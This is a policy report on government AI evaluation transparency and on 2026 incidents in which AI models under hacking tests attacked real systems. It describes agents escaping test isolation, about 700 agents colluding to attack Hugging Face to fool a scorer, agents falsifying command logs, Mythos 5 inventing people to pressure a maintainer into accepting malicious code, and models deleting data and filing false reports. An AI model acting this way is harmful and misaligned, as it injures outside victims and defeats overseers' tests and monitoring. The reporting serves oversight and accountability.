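The best argument for secrecy is that the government can publish a withheld result later but can't take back a published one. Suppose CAISI finds that a new American model is unusually good at breaking into a certain kind of network and that one type of attack gets past the model's safeguards. A foreign intelligence service that read the report would learn which model to steal or misuse and where to begin. Officials might have only days before a launch to decide which details are safe to publish. Several reports that look harmless separately could also reveal a lot together.

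The government's tests may be sensitive because the NSA knows about weaknesses and attack methods that other people don't, and detailed scores could reveal some of them. Developers may also be more willing to hand over models with the safeguards removed if they trust the government to keep the results private. The Congressional Research Service warned that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems a target, which is another reason to limit who sees those details.

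Budd accepts much of this. In his letter, reproduced in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), he agreed with the administration's efforts to protect infrastructure and praised the NSA's expertise. He also warned that adversaries might steal American technology or tamper with AI systems. He asked only that CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible".

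These are good reasons to withhold attack methods and delay some results, but much weaker reasons not to disclose that CAISI tested a model or whether the model crossed a danger threshold. UK AISI published Mythos Preview's hacking scores without explaining how to reproduce its attacks. The June halt also had no public end date.

The administration's own publications weaken its case further. In July CAISI publicly reported that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help develop cyberattacks, and that people who run the model themselves can bypass them anyway. If naming a model with weak safeguards helps attackers too much, publishing this report was risky, especially since nobody can withdraw the model. A defender of the policy could reply that attackers would soon have found out for themselves, and that American businesses needed the warning. Both points are reasonable, but they also apply to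 popular American models.

The argument for secrecy is weakest when applied to the framework. Officials had already classified the tests and thresholds, so they could have published the remaining rules without revealing either. Developers need to know those rules to follow them, and outsiders need them to judge whether the government treats companies equally.

### Objections from Congress and outside experts

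Budd argued for publication mainly on grounds of competition, writing that open findings help researchers and companies build better models and better tests. He also cited a report that had been useful to the public, CAISI's findings on security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which helped businesses avoid unsafe products. He sent his letter to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June. The Associated Press later dated Congress's questions about the halt to August, almost two months after Budd had asked.

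Khanna's letter of 13 August to Lutnick, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), was more critical. He asked Lutnick to justify the removal of CAISI's directors, the deletion of the page about the testing agreements and the block on publishing assessments, and to reply by 1 September. He also asked whether CAISI would keep testing Chinese models for propaganda. He was concerned that Chinese models were improving quickly while the government said less about how they manipulate information.

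The two letters come from different parties, but both concentrate on Chinese models, about which CAISI still publishes a fair amount. Neither directly asks for a public report on a named American model, which is the most obvious gap. However, Budd's request for CAISI's research in general and Khanna's question about blocked assessments would both cover such a report.

Janet Egan, a technology policy researcher, objected more generally in a post shared by Marcus (2026). She supported national security agencies' involvement in AI but argued that hiding CAISI's evaluations would not make the field more secure and would mean "fewer eyes on the science". The science of testing is still immature, and outside experts can catch errors in a published evaluation. Epoch AI's review of Mythos Preview, for instance, relied on scores that UK AISI had published.

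Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead lawyer in the case, was more concerned about abuse of power. She told Marcus that criteria known only to a few powerful officials and companies were "fertile ground for corruption". There is no evidence that corruption influenced the Fable 5 directive. But the administration was in an open dispute with Anthropic when it issued the directive, and without seeing the finding, outsiders can't tell whether the directive was a sound security decision or a vindictive one. Publishing even a short summary would have helped the government if its evidence was good.

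### CAISI's leadership and the White House

CAISI lost another director in July, when Fall resigned after about three months. Khanna's letter says in one place that he resigned and in another that the White House ousted him. The Associated Press reported a resignation. Arvind Raman became acting director while remaining head of NIST, and CAISI still had no permanent director in November.

The Associated Press also reported in November that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre.

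Some critics fear the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would lead such work. Others think closer contact with the president's staff could bring a small centre more attention and money.

The critics' concern is reasonable, but CAISI already had little independence. It belongs to a department whose secretary answers to the president, and before the new arrangement the White House had removed one director and, according to the Journal, stopped the centre's reports. Informal reporting could still reduce its independence further. If White House staff see results while testers are still writing them up, they can ask for changes before the report is finished, and an informal request may leave no record.

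The Associated Press contrasted this with car safety. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls, analyses the results and publishes them, so buyers can find out how a particular car performed. It too is part of the executive branch, which shows that an agency within that branch can publish results that manufacturers dislike.

In September Trump asked leading AI companies to undertake "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. His administration has not said how it will monitor their compliance. CAISI has the staff and access to check at least some of their claims, but under the current halt the public might never see what it finds.

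## Two governments publish test results on a Chinese model, Kimi K3

On 23 July 2026, CAISI and UK AISI jointly published test results on Kimi K3, the newest model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. This was about six weeks after the reported order to CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews. People could already use K3 online, and Moonshot planned to release the model's weights by 27 July. Once the weights were released, anyone with enough computing power would be able to run a copy, and Moonshot would never be able to withdraw it.

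### How Kimi K3 scored

UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking. The first test, ExploitBench, comes from Carnegie Mellon University and uses 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. A model builds the most powerful attack it can from each flaw and earns credit for each milestone it reaches, out of 16. The most serious milestone is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take control of the target.

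The second test was The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated company network that UK AISI had used on Mythos Preview in April. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the exact ExploitBench percentages.

| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Flaws exploited to full code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
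| Steps completed in The Last Ones | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

K3 took over the whole simulated network in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models had done so in six and seven. One success in ten is consistent with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%, so the average number of steps completed is more informative. K3 averaged 17 steps, close to the 16 that Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February, averaged in UK AISI's April report. Chris McGuire, a senior fellow interviewed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, took the joint assessment to mean that K3 was about six months behind American models in hacking.

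The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. UK AISI had reached much the same conclusion about Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. K3 succeeded less often, but its weights were about to become public.

The institutes called the results preliminary. They ran only some of their tests because of K3's "hosting setup", which they didn't explain. CAISI had tested GLM-5.2 by downloading the weights and running the model on its own servers, but K3's weights weren't public yet, so the testers presumably had to use the model on someone else's servers. K3's overall hacking estimate is also based on ExploitBench alone, whereas the other models' estimates use more tests. The institutes updated the page on 12 August without saying what had changed.

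### What the safeguards finding covers

K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop attacks or carry out offensive operations during the tests. The institutes gave no refusal rate for K3 and no equivalent result for the American models, which they tested with system-level safeguards (such as filters around the model) switched off. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much help an attacker would get from the versions the public can use.

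CAISI's earlier report on GLM-5.2 was more useful on this point, because CAISI also tested public versions of Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 with their safeguards on. It found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but never refused during ten ExploitBench tasks. A model can therefore do well on a test of refusals and still help an attacker who doesn't reveal bad intentions. K3 may have the same weakness, or it may hardly refuse at all.

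After 27 July the difference would matter less, since people who have a model's weights can often remove its safeguards. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the same month, warned that releasing the weights of a model that is good at hacking creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". It found that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The institute treats this gap as time for defenders to prepare.

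Four days is very little time to prepare for K3. Results on leading American models can give defenders months of warning about what they may later face from a model that anyone can download, which is a good reason to publish those results too.

### A warning or an American lead

When K3 launched, David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, said it showed "how you lose the AI race" and warned about American regulation, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows*. A week later, he backed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had cited the joint assessment as proof that American models were ahead, and wrote that the panic over Kimi had to stop, according to InternetUA's *Паніка через Kimi має припинитися* (2026). Sacks credited the American lead to light regulation, the same policy he had argued for when K3 looked strong.

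Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, also treated the results as a challenge to Washington's anxiety about Chinese AI. Ro Khanna, the Democrat who had complained about CAISI's missing censorship findings, focused on the safeguards. In an August letter to Lutnick, published by Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP, he asked how the department would respond to the safeguard results. He also cited an outside researcher's report that K3 had escaped a test environment and reached the open internet.

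Both readings are accurate. K3 was well behind the American models and would also help with an attack. But the warning matters more to a business with a poorly defended network, because the existence of a stronger American model does not protect that business.

The American lead is also an alarming finding. With some of their safeguards off, the leading American models achieved full code execution on about half the flaws. The public learned this only from a comparison in a report on a Chinese model, and the report did not name the American models, as Shen pointed out.

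Six days earlier, CAISI had named the American models in its GLM-5.2 report. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview scored 57.2%, GPT-5.5 40.7% and Opus 4.8 38.1%, all below the unnamed models' average of 76.2%. The unnamed models were probably newer and more capable, though a change in the test setup might explain some of the difference, since GLM-5.2's score rose from 21.4% to 24.4% between the two reports.

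### What Moonshot knew and published

UK AISI had announced plans to test K3 once the weights were public, so Moonshot could have known a test was coming but would have had reason to expect it later. The institutes did not mention any contact with Moonshot in their assessment, so it is unclear whether they gave the company advance notice or a chance to comment. Neither The Decoder nor TechInformed included a reply from Moonshot in its coverage, though the company may have responded elsewhere.

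Advance notice would have been courteous, but it might not have achieved much. Moonshot could have trained K3 to refuse more requests, but users could then have undone that training. Delaying the release of the weights would have been more effective, but Moonshot posted them on 27 July, as planned.

Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*, introduced K3 as the company's most capable model and advertised its performance in coding, knowledge work and reasoning. Moonshot later published a technical report and a custom licence, according to TechInformed.

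Another Chinese developer, Z.ai, published no hacking or safeguards results for GLM-5.2, according to CAISI. When it released its next model, GLM-5.3, in August, it published scores on ExploitBench and another hacking test. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that Z.ai also held back the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model. Z.ai's approach shows that a company can leave time for outside testing before it releases open weights, though there is no evidence that CAISI's reports prompted the change.

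### The earlier reports and the missing censorship findings

CAISI first reported on Chinese models in September 2025, when it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. It found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks) running on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times more likely to follow an attacker's planted instructions than agents running on the American models. Lutnick said in the announcement that "American AI dominates", and he made a similar argument about K3 the next year.

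| Chinese models tested | CAISI's report published | Hacking ability | Safeguards | Censorship or propaganda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | 30 September 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 12 December 2025 | Yes | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 May 2026 | Yes | No | No |
| GLM-5.2 | 17 July 2026 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kimi K3, with UK AISI | 23 July 2026 | Yes | Briefly | No |

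When CAISI evaluated censorship in Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, it found that the model agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese, but only 7% in English. This finding would be useful to a company choosing a model for Chinese-speaking customers.

Khanna's complaint that CAISI no longer publishes such findings fits the later reports. But the change came before the June halt, since the DeepSeek V4 Pro report of 1 May already left them out. Their absence from the K3 assessment is reasonable, since that was a preliminary test that covered only hacking. The V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 reports left them out even though both covered many subjects and CAISI ran the weights itself. CAISI may have stopped running the censorship tests or may be keeping the results private.

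The V4 Pro report also shows why it helps when someone other than the developer chooses the tests. In DeepSeek's own results, the model matched American models released about two months earlier. CAISI (2026) used a wider set of tests, which it had chosen before seeing any results, and put the gap at about eight months.

CAISI calculates such gaps by estimating an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. The model's chance of success is 1/(1 + e^(δ−θ)), which is 50% when ability equals difficulty. CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so GPT-5.5's odds on a given task were about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI derives the gap in months by comparing the scores with those of older American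 models, so the gap depends on which tasks CAISI includes.

### Do governments report more readily on foreign models?

Since it was renamed in June 2025, the American government's CAISI has published reports on at least six releases by Chinese developers, counting GLM-5.3, but none devoted to an American model. It has evaluated some unreleased models, so it probably had American results it could have published.

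Favouritism is harder to judge in Britain's case because nearly all frontier developers are foreign. UK AISI has published unwelcome findings about American models, and its study of open-weight models compares named American and Chinese models on the same tests, so it doesn't seem to protect an ally's companies. Google DeepMind, which is based in London but American-owned, comes closest to a domestic developer. The institute said nothing publicly about DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, but a single case is weak evidence of favouritism.

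A fairly innocent explanation for the American pattern is that CAISI's agreements with American developers may promise confidentiality. But CAISI needs no agreement to test a model that anyone can download, and it can't lose access to that model by criticising it.

This probably explains some of the difference, but CAISI can publish at least some findings about American models. Its GLM-5.2 report includes named scores for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with system-level safeguards off, a configuration that ordinary customers can't get. Either the agreements allow CAISI to publish such results or the developers consented. CAISI also published safeguards results for the public versions of American models, which it could have tested as a customer. A full report might still need permission that a few comparison scores did not.

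Public weights are a good reason to report on Chinese models, because others can check the results and the developer can't recall a dangerous model. But they don't fully explain the K3 assessment, which the institutes published before the weights were available. The public could already use K3 by then, but the same is true of a closed American model once it goes on sale.

Politics is part of the explanation. CAISI was following the AI Action Plan, and officials used the DeepSeek and K3 results to promote American AI. While it was testing K3, the administration was also accusing Moonshot of training the model on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model, a practice known as distillation. UK AISI's participation makes the K3 results more credible.

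But CAISI also found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven tests, and it dropped the censorship findings, which were some of the most damaging to Chinese developers. So its reports are not simply propaganda. The published results look sound, and the bias is mainly in which models CAISI reports on.

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wants the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese model release, according to a Chinese translation of its report in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026). The proposal would make the imbalance more formal. It would also be hard to do well, since the K3 assessment took seven days and covered only hacking.

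Even Chinese models don't all get a prompt public report. In October Moonshot announced a stronger successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and promised to release its weights on 4 November (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). In early December NIST's list of the centre's publications included no assessment of K3.1 Pro, but the list may be incomplete, since it also omits the Kimi K2 Thinking report.

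## OpenAI and Anthropic report that models attacked real systems during tests

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' computers during hacking tests. On 21 July OpenAI reported a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. On 30 July Anthropic reported break-ins at three organisations, which it did not name. Both developers had meant to keep the models off the internet, but the models got online and attacked outside systems while trying to pass the tests. These were incidents as well as adverse findings, because they had victims outside the laboratory.

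### Hugging Face goes public first

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into its systems, but it did not yet know whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI said the agent was its own. Most of the dates below come from a technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Models in training reach the internet; an OpenAI team notices forbidden internet access at about this time |
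| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about a hacking test; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that an internal software store has been compromised and takes it offline |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Models break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face tells the public |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data |
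| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to start shutting down the hacking test |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its models to the break-in and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

Once OpenAI made the connection, it told Hugging Face the same day and the public a day later. But the attack had ended a week earlier without OpenAI noticing it. The alert on 19 July concerned a separate attack by models on OpenAI's own systems. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) described the break-in at Hugging Face and then wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". Many readers would have taken this to mean that OpenAI caught the attack itself, although the statement also credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity on its own systems.

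Hugging Face would probably have traced the attack to OpenAI before long, even if OpenAI had said nothing. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July, Hugging Face's investigation had already turned up the name of an OpenAI server.

The July statement left out the warnings from May to early July. OpenAI discussed some of the earlier events in August at Black Hat, a security conference, and described the rest in its technical report, where it conceded that "some early signals" could have triggered an earlier response. This is the most damaging part of the account, because OpenAI restarted its hacking tests two days after finding the compromise of 5 July. It had reported the flaw involved to JFrog, the software's maker, on 6 July under coordinated disclosure, but the models then found a different flaw in the same software.

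More details came out on 28 July, when Hugging Face published a 23-page report and OpenAI added seven bullet points to its own statement (Fortune, 2026). In one of them, OpenAI disclosed that the models had also used exposed passwords or keys to get into four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more accounts during other tests. OpenAI said it was notifying the services' owners. In August it still identified one of the affected companies only as "Organization 1". Neither the July statement nor its updates mention notifying a government authority.

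### What METR could check

OpenAI invited METR to investigate, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on the same day as OpenAI's technical report. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data. They received about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the models had exchanged. METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

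The investigators confirmed OpenAI's basic account, that its models attacked Hugging Face to get a good test result. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that the public had previously believed one or two agents were responsible.

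METR also disagreed with OpenAI's July explanation of the agents' goal. OpenAI had written that the agents targeted Hugging Face because it might hold the test's solutions. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's August report stayed closer to its original explanation. METR had not seen that report before publication, so the two accounts were never reconciled. The difference matters because a developer can hide an answer key fairly easily, but a model that tries to deceive the scorer could undermine almost any test.

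The investigation was weakest on disclosure, because METR could not check how quickly OpenAI recognised what had happened or told Hugging Face. OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, a period that ended before OpenAI connected its models to the break-in. OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to fix the problems were also out of scope. Apart from what Hugging Face made public, the dates in the table rely largely on OpenAI's account.

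The evidence also had problems. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had falsified the record of the commands they ran, although only on a small scale. The transcripts were so long that METR had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which it called "often-unreliable". Even a developer that wants to report everything may struggle to establish what its models did.

METR acknowledged that it didn't want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, and that this affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. It stood by its conclusions, several of which were unwelcome to OpenAI, but readers can't tell how the report would have differed without this concern.

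### Anthropic searches its old tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check whether its own models had done something similar. On 23 July, Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests and began reviewing 141,006 test runs, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). By the next day, it had found three incidents involving six runs. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but the test environments were connected because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built them.

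Anthropic tried to contact all three victims on 27 July and reached two, neither of which had noticed the break-in. Anthropic's report is a better example of voluntary disclosure than OpenAI's because the victims might never have found out otherwise.

Anthropic could have told the victims sooner. It identified the incidents on a Friday and notified the victims the following Monday, whereas OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection. Stopping the tests had removed the danger from Anthropic's own models. But the models had got in with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and other attackers could have used the same weaknesses over the weekend.

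Anthropic named Irregular and the two publicly known models involved, but withheld the victims' names and nearly all the transcripts. It promised to release one transcript with light redactions and said it would work to release the others once it could do so without exposing the victims. Protecting the victims is a good reason to withhold those transcripts, although Anthropic gave no date for releasing them.

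It is less clear whether Anthropic contacted everyone affected in July. In one incident, a model published a malicious software package to a public registry, and the package ran on 15 real systems before the registry removed it. One belonged to a security company, which Anthropic counted among the three victims. Anthropic notified the registry but did not say who owned the other 14 systems or whether it had traced them.

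### A fourth incident and a revised explanation

On 9 September Anthropic disclosed a fourth break-in, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January. The company's July search, which relied on an AI agent, had missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Anthropic found them in August while gathering material for METR, which had not yet begun the investigation Anthropic had asked it to do. Anthropic said it had notified all the affected parties, but Reuters noted that it gave few details of the incident.

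| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic's first three | Anthropic's fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it happened | 11–13 July | April at the earliest | January |
| Who detected it first | The victim | Anthropic, on 24 July | Anthropic, in August |
| When the developer told the victims | 20 July | 27 July, with one still to reach | By 9 September |
| When the developer told the public | 21 July, after the victim had | 30 July | 9 September |

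The September post also corrected the July one. In July, Anthropic had said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' behaviour, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models had disregarded considerable evidence that their targets were real. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what the models wrote.

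In July, Anthropic reported that its newest model had stopped an attack on its own after identifying the target as real, and gave this as a reason for "cautious optimism". When researchers later reran the model from points in the same transcript, it usually continued the attack, so the original stop may have been chance.

A graphic in the September post adds that Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records at one victim. The July report described this case as the most serious of the three and mentioned stolen credentials and access to several hundred rows of data, but not the deletion. Readers of the July report alone would have underestimated the harm, though Anthropic may not have known about the deletion at the time.

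Anthropic deserves credit for these corrections, which are normal when a report is published within a week. Waiting until September would have made the first report more accurate but left other developers without a warning for six more weeks.

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic expanded its search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because Anthropic already knew about the four incidents, which probably made them easier to find than unknown ones. Even if they were a fair test, a search that catches only about 40% of such incidents could still have found all four.

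METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader than its arrangement with OpenAI was. It runs for eight weeks at first and can be extended. It also gives METR transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information. METR should therefore be better able to judge whether the search missed anything.

### Whether any law required the reports

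Probably no AI law required the companies to report these incidents, though the EU Code's rule on serious cybersecurity breaches may be an exception. A California official had said the Hugging Face break-in fell below the state's reporting threshold. Anthropic's incidents would probably have fallen below it too, since there is no sign that anyone was killed or injured. Data-breach laws may also have required the victims to report, but they could hardly do so until someone told them about the break-in.

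Both developers would have met California's 15-day deadline in July. OpenAI went public one day after connecting its models to the break-in, and Anthropic six days after finding its three incidents. The long delays came before discovery. Anthropic took more than three months to find its April incident and about seven to find the one from January. A reporting deadline would not have sped up either discovery. A duty to monitor tests, or to search old ones after another developer reports a problem, would have helped more.

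The White House tried to impose a reporting duty in October, after Anthropic disclosed further incidents. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. The department had not processed any of them, and an official said nobody had hacked its systems. A model had also sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic discovered such incidents in late September and told the State Department on 8 October.

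The White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately and that this was "not optional". It also demanded full transparency to the public, which is more transparency than the administration had allowed CAISI. But the task force named no penalty and cited only a memorandum of understanding with the developers, not a statute, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that failed to disclose an incident.

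### The Federal Trade Commission's subpoenas

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has stronger powers to make companies hand over information. On 30 September a spokesperson confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies (Walker, 2026, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*). The investigation reportedly began before OpenAI's July disclosure.

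On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas, each more than 50 pages. A source told Axios that the agency requested documents on security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. The FTC also planned to question executives and send demands to other AI organisations. It confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*) but declined to comment further.

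*FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI promised to "engage constructively with the FTC". Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had answered Axios's questions when the investigation became public.

The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. It would probably struggle to punish a company just for failing to report an incident when no law required it to. It could more easily argue that a company had misled customers by advertising its models as safe while knowing about serious incidents. The subpoenas request marketing materials, which fits this approach.

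The investigation could uncover incidents that the companies never disclosed, but the public might not hear about them soon, because the FTC generally keeps documents it obtains this way confidential. It could also make developers more cautious about what they publish, since regulators and opposing lawyers can use a detailed incident report against the company. On 29 September a public interest law group sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, two months after OpenAI had taken responsibility for it. But companies also take a risk by staying silent. Florida's attorney general cited news reports of undisclosed incidents when asking a court for an injunction against OpenAI.

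FTC chair Andrew Ferguson has accused AI firms of trying to panic Americans into supporting regulation that would shut out smaller competitors. That motive might explain some of the companies' general warnings, but it doesn't explain these incident reports well. OpenAI gained little by revealing that its staff had let a hacking test continue after an alert.

### How much went unreported

In late September unnamed sources told Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, many of them not public. The figure is hard to interpret because it includes failed attempts to get around safeguards and tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, and most of the incidents are not known to have caused real-world harm. Developers run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, so even a low rate of misbehaviour produces a large total. Anthropic, for example,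 reported in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that the model tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs in an experiment where it could not complete the task otherwise. A rate like this is more informative than a raw total that combines such attempts with actual break-ins.

There is better evidence that the July disclosures were incomplete. On 28 July OpenAI said it had been finding "a small number of cases" in which models used exposed credentials on other services. By late September, OpenAI and outside researchers had disclosed that the company's agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users online, breached an Australian government website and tried to hack other sites. Some of this may have happened after July. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, still considered the Hugging Face incident the most severe, but he admitted that the company's review had "not been as fast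 as we would have liked".

It is similarly unclear to outsiders why Anthropic discovered the visa applications only after publishing the results of its search of 481 million transcripts. At least one application predated the search. The search may have missed it or not covered the relevant test, or Anthropic may have found it and judged it less severe than a break-in.

Other developers probably have incidents to report as well. According to The Decoder, METR had already documented dozens of cases across all the major AI companies in which agents clearly violated their developers' or users' intentions, though not all of these would have had outside victims. OpenAI and Anthropic have published the most about their models' misbehavior, but this doesn't show that their models behave worst, because a developer that never searched its old tests would have a cleaner public record.

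Voluntary reports are much more useful when they describe how the developer searched for incidents as well as what it found. Anthropic stated how many runs it had reviewed in July, so readers could see in September how limited that first search had been. OpenAI reported a "small number of cases" without giving such a number, so readers can't tell whether it checked a few hundred runs or every test it had.

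## The UK institute reports an incident in its own testing

On 4 August 2026, five days after Anthropic disclosed its first three break-ins, UK AISI reported that models had targeted real people and organisations during one of its hacking tests. The incident was both an adverse finding about models from Anthropic and OpenAI and a failure by the institute. No reporting law applied to the institute, so it decided what to publish and when.

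### The test and the 19 actions

The institute ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare a new simulated computer network with one it already used, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. In each run, a model had to break into one of the networks and complete a task such as finding a protected piece of data. Staff gave the models internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. Staff also switched off the filters that developers use to block help with hacking. Both choices were standard in the institute's hacking tests at the time.

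In ten runs, a model went beyond the test and acted against outsiders on the live internet. The institute counted 19 such unsanctioned actions.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models combined | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The number of runs is more informative than the number of actions, because most actions came from one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. Even the nine Mythos 5 runs were not fully independent, since some agents found and reused accounts that others had left online. The clean record of the other five models doesn't prove much, because they averaged only about nine runs each.

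In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. The iTnews article *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported that Mythos 5 had mistaken two real developers for part of the exercise.

The institute found no evidence of real-world harm "to the best of our knowledge", according to its technical report, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog (Willison (2026)). This is probably right if harm means damaged computers or stolen data. But real people had to deal with an attack and with fake identities, and a member of the public opened some of the malicious code, though they suspected what it was and used an isolated environment. The institute acknowledged that in several cases the margin between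 failure and success was narrow.

### From the alert to the public report

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 25 July | The unsanctioned activity begins |
| 28 July, morning | Security monitoring flags unusual data leaving a test system; within an hour, the institute stops all the runs and isolates the machines |
| 28 July, later | The institute cuts off access to the models and briefs authorities, including the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) |
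| By 4 August | The institute reviews all 122 runs, notifies GitHub and contacts others affected |
| 4 August | The institute publishes a blog post and a technical report |
| 1 October | The institute announces that it has changed its security and is resuming most tests |
| 23 October | The institute and Anthropic publish separate analyses of the models' behaviour |

Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports the 28 July briefing and gives the technical report's length as 35 pages. The NCSC is the government's cyber defence agency, and GitHub is the website that hosted the software project.

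The institute responded quickly once it noticed the problem. It went public a week after the alert, about as quickly as Anthropic had after finding its own incidents. But nobody was watching the models' actions as the test ran, and the alert came from general network monitoring after the activity had been going on for about three days.

Telling GitHub before the public fit the practice of coordinated disclosure, because GitHub could remove the fake accounts and code the models had left behind. GitHub and the institute together notified the users involved. The blog post doesn't give dates for any of this, or for when Anthropic and OpenAI learned of the incident. The timing matters most for the maintainer, who had already seen the malicious code but probably didn't know it came from a British government test, and so had good reason to think a criminal was responsible until someone explained.

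The institute deserves credit for reporting the incident, because the model had disguised where its traffic came from and outsiders might never have traced the attack to the institute. Still, the institute might have struggled to keep the incident secret, since another GitHub user had publicly identified the code as malicious and GitHub needed to know about the fake accounts.

### What the institute left out

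The institute did not name the software project. That is reasonable, since naming it would expose a maintainer who had done nothing wrong and might make users distrust software that was never compromised.

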